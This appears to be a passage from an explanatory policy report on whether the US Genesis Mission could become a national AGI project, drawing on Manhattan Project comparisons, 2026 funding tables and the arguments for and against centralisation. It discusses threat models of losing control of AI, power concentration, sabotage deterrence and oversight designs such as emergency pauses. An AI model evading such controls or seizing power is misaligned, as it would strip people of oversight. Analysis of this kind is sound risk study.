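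The goals also differ in how easily success can be judged. Groves had to build a bomb, and it would be clear whether he had done so. The Energy Department wants to double the productivity of American science within a decade, but there is no agreed way to measure that. In 2035, Gil and a critic could disagree about whether the department had succeeded because they were using different measures.

### Whether AGI is among its aims

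The founding order does not mention AGI, and the projects chosen so far are tools for particular sciences. Like a program that plays Go, a model that predicts the structure of RNA is built for one task and could not do an accountant's job.

Two passages about Genesis are at most weak evidence of a hidden AGI project. One requires the platform to be able to support "large-scale model training", and in the other Trump wrote that the mission would bring a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". An AGI project would need both, and agents that automate laboratory work might one day help to automate AI research too. But every large scientific computing programme now trains models, and Genesis researchers get advanced AI models from the companies that make them.

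The government's September renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence" makes Genesis sound much closer to AGI than it is. In July the Energy Department announced projects for "AI-driven" discovery, and by October it was announcing awards in the same programme "to advance Super Intelligence". The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now says the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and presents Genesis as its flagship science programme. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) explains that the change left existing legal definitions alone for now. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies had not adopted the new term by December.

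### Public and private money in 2026

The federal figures below are the main AI sums that officials or reporters have disclosed for 2026 and fiscal year 2027. The company figures are capital spending forecasts that the companies gave investors early in 2026.

| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, for Genesis | More than $5 billion | Promised, largely from existing budgets |
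| White House request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers |
| Senate draft for Genesis work | Up to $467.8 million | Not law in late November |
| Secret request for the spy agencies' chips | $9 billion | Awaiting Congress in May |
| Companies, for Genesis | $2.5 billion | Promised as computing time, access to models and other help |
| Amazon | About $200 billion | Forecast |
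| Alphabet, the owner of Google | $175–185 billion | Forecast |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | Forecast |

The three companies together expected to invest between $490 billion and $520 billion. The Genesis commitments and the whole secret request add up to about $14 billion, less than 3 per cent of the low end of that range.

The corporate and federal figures aren't strictly comparable. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and much of the companies' equipment serves customers who have no interest in AGI. The federal rows leave out the Pentagon's ordinary purchases of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they rent much of their computing power from larger companies, so including them would count some equipment twice. Even if only half of the three companies' investment went to AI, it would still be more than 17 times the $14 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several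 corporate-funded "AI Manhattan Projects" were already under way. By share of national income, that description now understates the spending.

### What follows when companies hold the staff, chips and models

The Manhattan Project also depended on companies. The chemical firm DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, but the government paid for the plant, owned it and was the only customer. Genesis partly reverses this arrangement, since companies own the best models and lend them to government researchers.

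An American president who wanted a national AGI project today would therefore have to start by gaining control of what companies already have. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes one legal route, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires and direct who gets scarce supplies. If the government claimed enough of the best chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, and it would not have to nationalise any company. Whether the law allows this without approval from Congress or the courts is contested.

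Groves needed almost three years and whole new towns to build the bomb, but a government takeover through contracts could begin within weeks at data centres that already exist. The lack of a national AGI project in December 2026 is therefore only weak evidence about whether there will be one in 2028. The early signs would be paperwork: legal opinions, draft contracts, security clearances for company staff, or a study like the one Representative Harrigan proposed in June.

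Ownership also gives companies some power over the state. Officials can threaten a developer with lost contracts, but they may have trouble replacing its model. The NSA kept using Anthropic's model during the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Officials also depend on developers to tell them what the next model can do, as the encryption episode showed.

### The case for a national AGI project

The best-known argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought superintelligence would be too important to national security to leave to start-ups. He has since launched an investment fund based on his view of where AI is heading, so he has a financial interest in people believing his claims about the pace of progress.

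Security is the most practical reason for the government to run AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing a model. A stolen model would give a rival the benefit of billions of dollars of work. But the government can help guard a company without running it, and Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite the army's security.

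Another reason for a single project is coordination. Rival companies have an incentive to release models early because each fears that the others will. A single project could stop for six months without losing ground to another American laboratory. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists central control over safeguards and fewer organisations holding dangerous models among the advantages, which carries some weight because the paper opposes such a project. The pressure to move quickly would then come from China instead of other American companies, though, and a government may find it harder to accept losing to China than a company does to accept losing to Google.

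The third argument is that a public project would at least be accountable to elected leaders, whereas voters did not choose the heads of AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but describes how it might do so more safely. In this design, Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to approve or block the training of each new model. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint.

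Warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a system would deliver warnings faster, but a president in a race could still ignore them. The board would be a stronger check if Congress gave it real independence and later presidents respected that independence.

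### The case against

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a US state project to build AGI could provoke rivals. They imagine the government sending top researchers and huge numbers of chips to a compound in the desert. In their scenario, China could see the compound by satellite and would not wait for the United States to gain lasting dominance or lose control of what it had built. China might hack the project, sabotage it or, in the extreme case, bomb it. They call this threat "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already restrains the great powers.

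"Superintelligence Strategy" makes a stronger case against a bid for dominance than against government ownership. If China would sabotage a federal laboratory that was close to superintelligence, it would have the same reason to sabotage a private one, and private data centres are just as easy to see. Ownership could still matter, because Chinese leaders might treat a company's model as a product and a federal project as a weapon. Barnett and Scher doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace for long, since it works only while each side can see and reach the other's projects. Schmidt and Wang, two of the paper's authors, also have an interest in the question, because a national project could take over much of what companies like theirs do. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, who then led an AI data company, is now Meta's chief AI officer.

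Barnett and Scher make the broader case. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They rate four possible futures by how much of each danger they carry:

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
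| Companies lead, with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International ability to halt AI, followed by a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. Their preferred policy does best, as one would expect, but the first two rows are still informative. They rate the danger of loss of control as high with or without a national project, so they don't think a project would make it more likely. They expect a project to reduce misuse by terrorists and others but to increase the risk of war and of tyranny.

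The risk of tyranny comes from concentrating power. A president with the only superintelligence might no longer need the cooperation of voters, courts or soldiers. Supporters of a single government project can rightly answer that a company's chief executive with the only superintelligence would be no better. But rival companies can check one another, and the government can check all of them. A single government project would remove both checks unless Congress kept some oversight.

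A national race could also lead governments to neglect safety. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton thought scientists should accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Other physicists later disputed that anyone had worked to such a figure. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of losing control of 10 per cent or more, over 30,000 times as high. Hatz cites a model of technology races in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can even add to the danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

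The strongest reply to objections against a national AGI project is that companies are already competing to build AGI and would continue without one. This supports some kind of government control, but a state can license developers, inspect them or limit the pace of their work without building AGI itself. A national project becomes the best choice only if those milder measures would fail and the government would be more careful than the companies. The Manhattan Project gives little reason to expect such care, because it continued after Germany, its original rival, had dropped out of the race.

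### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison holds best for physical inputs and politics. A bomb needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries could make, and a frontier model needs advanced chips, almost all of which come from one company. Both technologies have peaceful and military uses and could do vast harm. In both cases, governments act out of fear of what a rival might be doing.

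It fails on several points that matter for a national project:

- The bomb was one weapon with one test. AI is useful in almost every industry, and no explosion in the desert will settle whether a system is AGI.
- Governments led nuclear research from early in the war. Companies lead AI research and sell the results to anyone who pays.
- Nobody can email a bomb. Once someone has stolen or published a trained model, others can copy it without making any chips.
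- Uranium is radioactive and inspectors can detect it. Chips give off nothing but heat.
- Hiroshima left little doubt about what the bomb could do. Experts and governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

In the 43 works that Hatz reviewed, researchers often use the nuclear comparison despite these differences, and sometimes because of them. Some use it to identify failures to avoid. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to preserve America's lead and refused. China could easily see an American offer to share AGI the same way if the United States had already built it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and each gained from limiting the number of other nuclear states.

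Others use the comparison to argue that drastic policies are possible, since for a few years after 1944 serious people in powerful positions discussed giving up national control of the atomic bomb, the most important weapon in the world. Hatz also cites historical work that found secrecy can damage both an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that agreements need. A hidden AGI project would have that problem from the start, because its leaders would be making decisions that affect every country with advice only from the few people allowed to know about the project.
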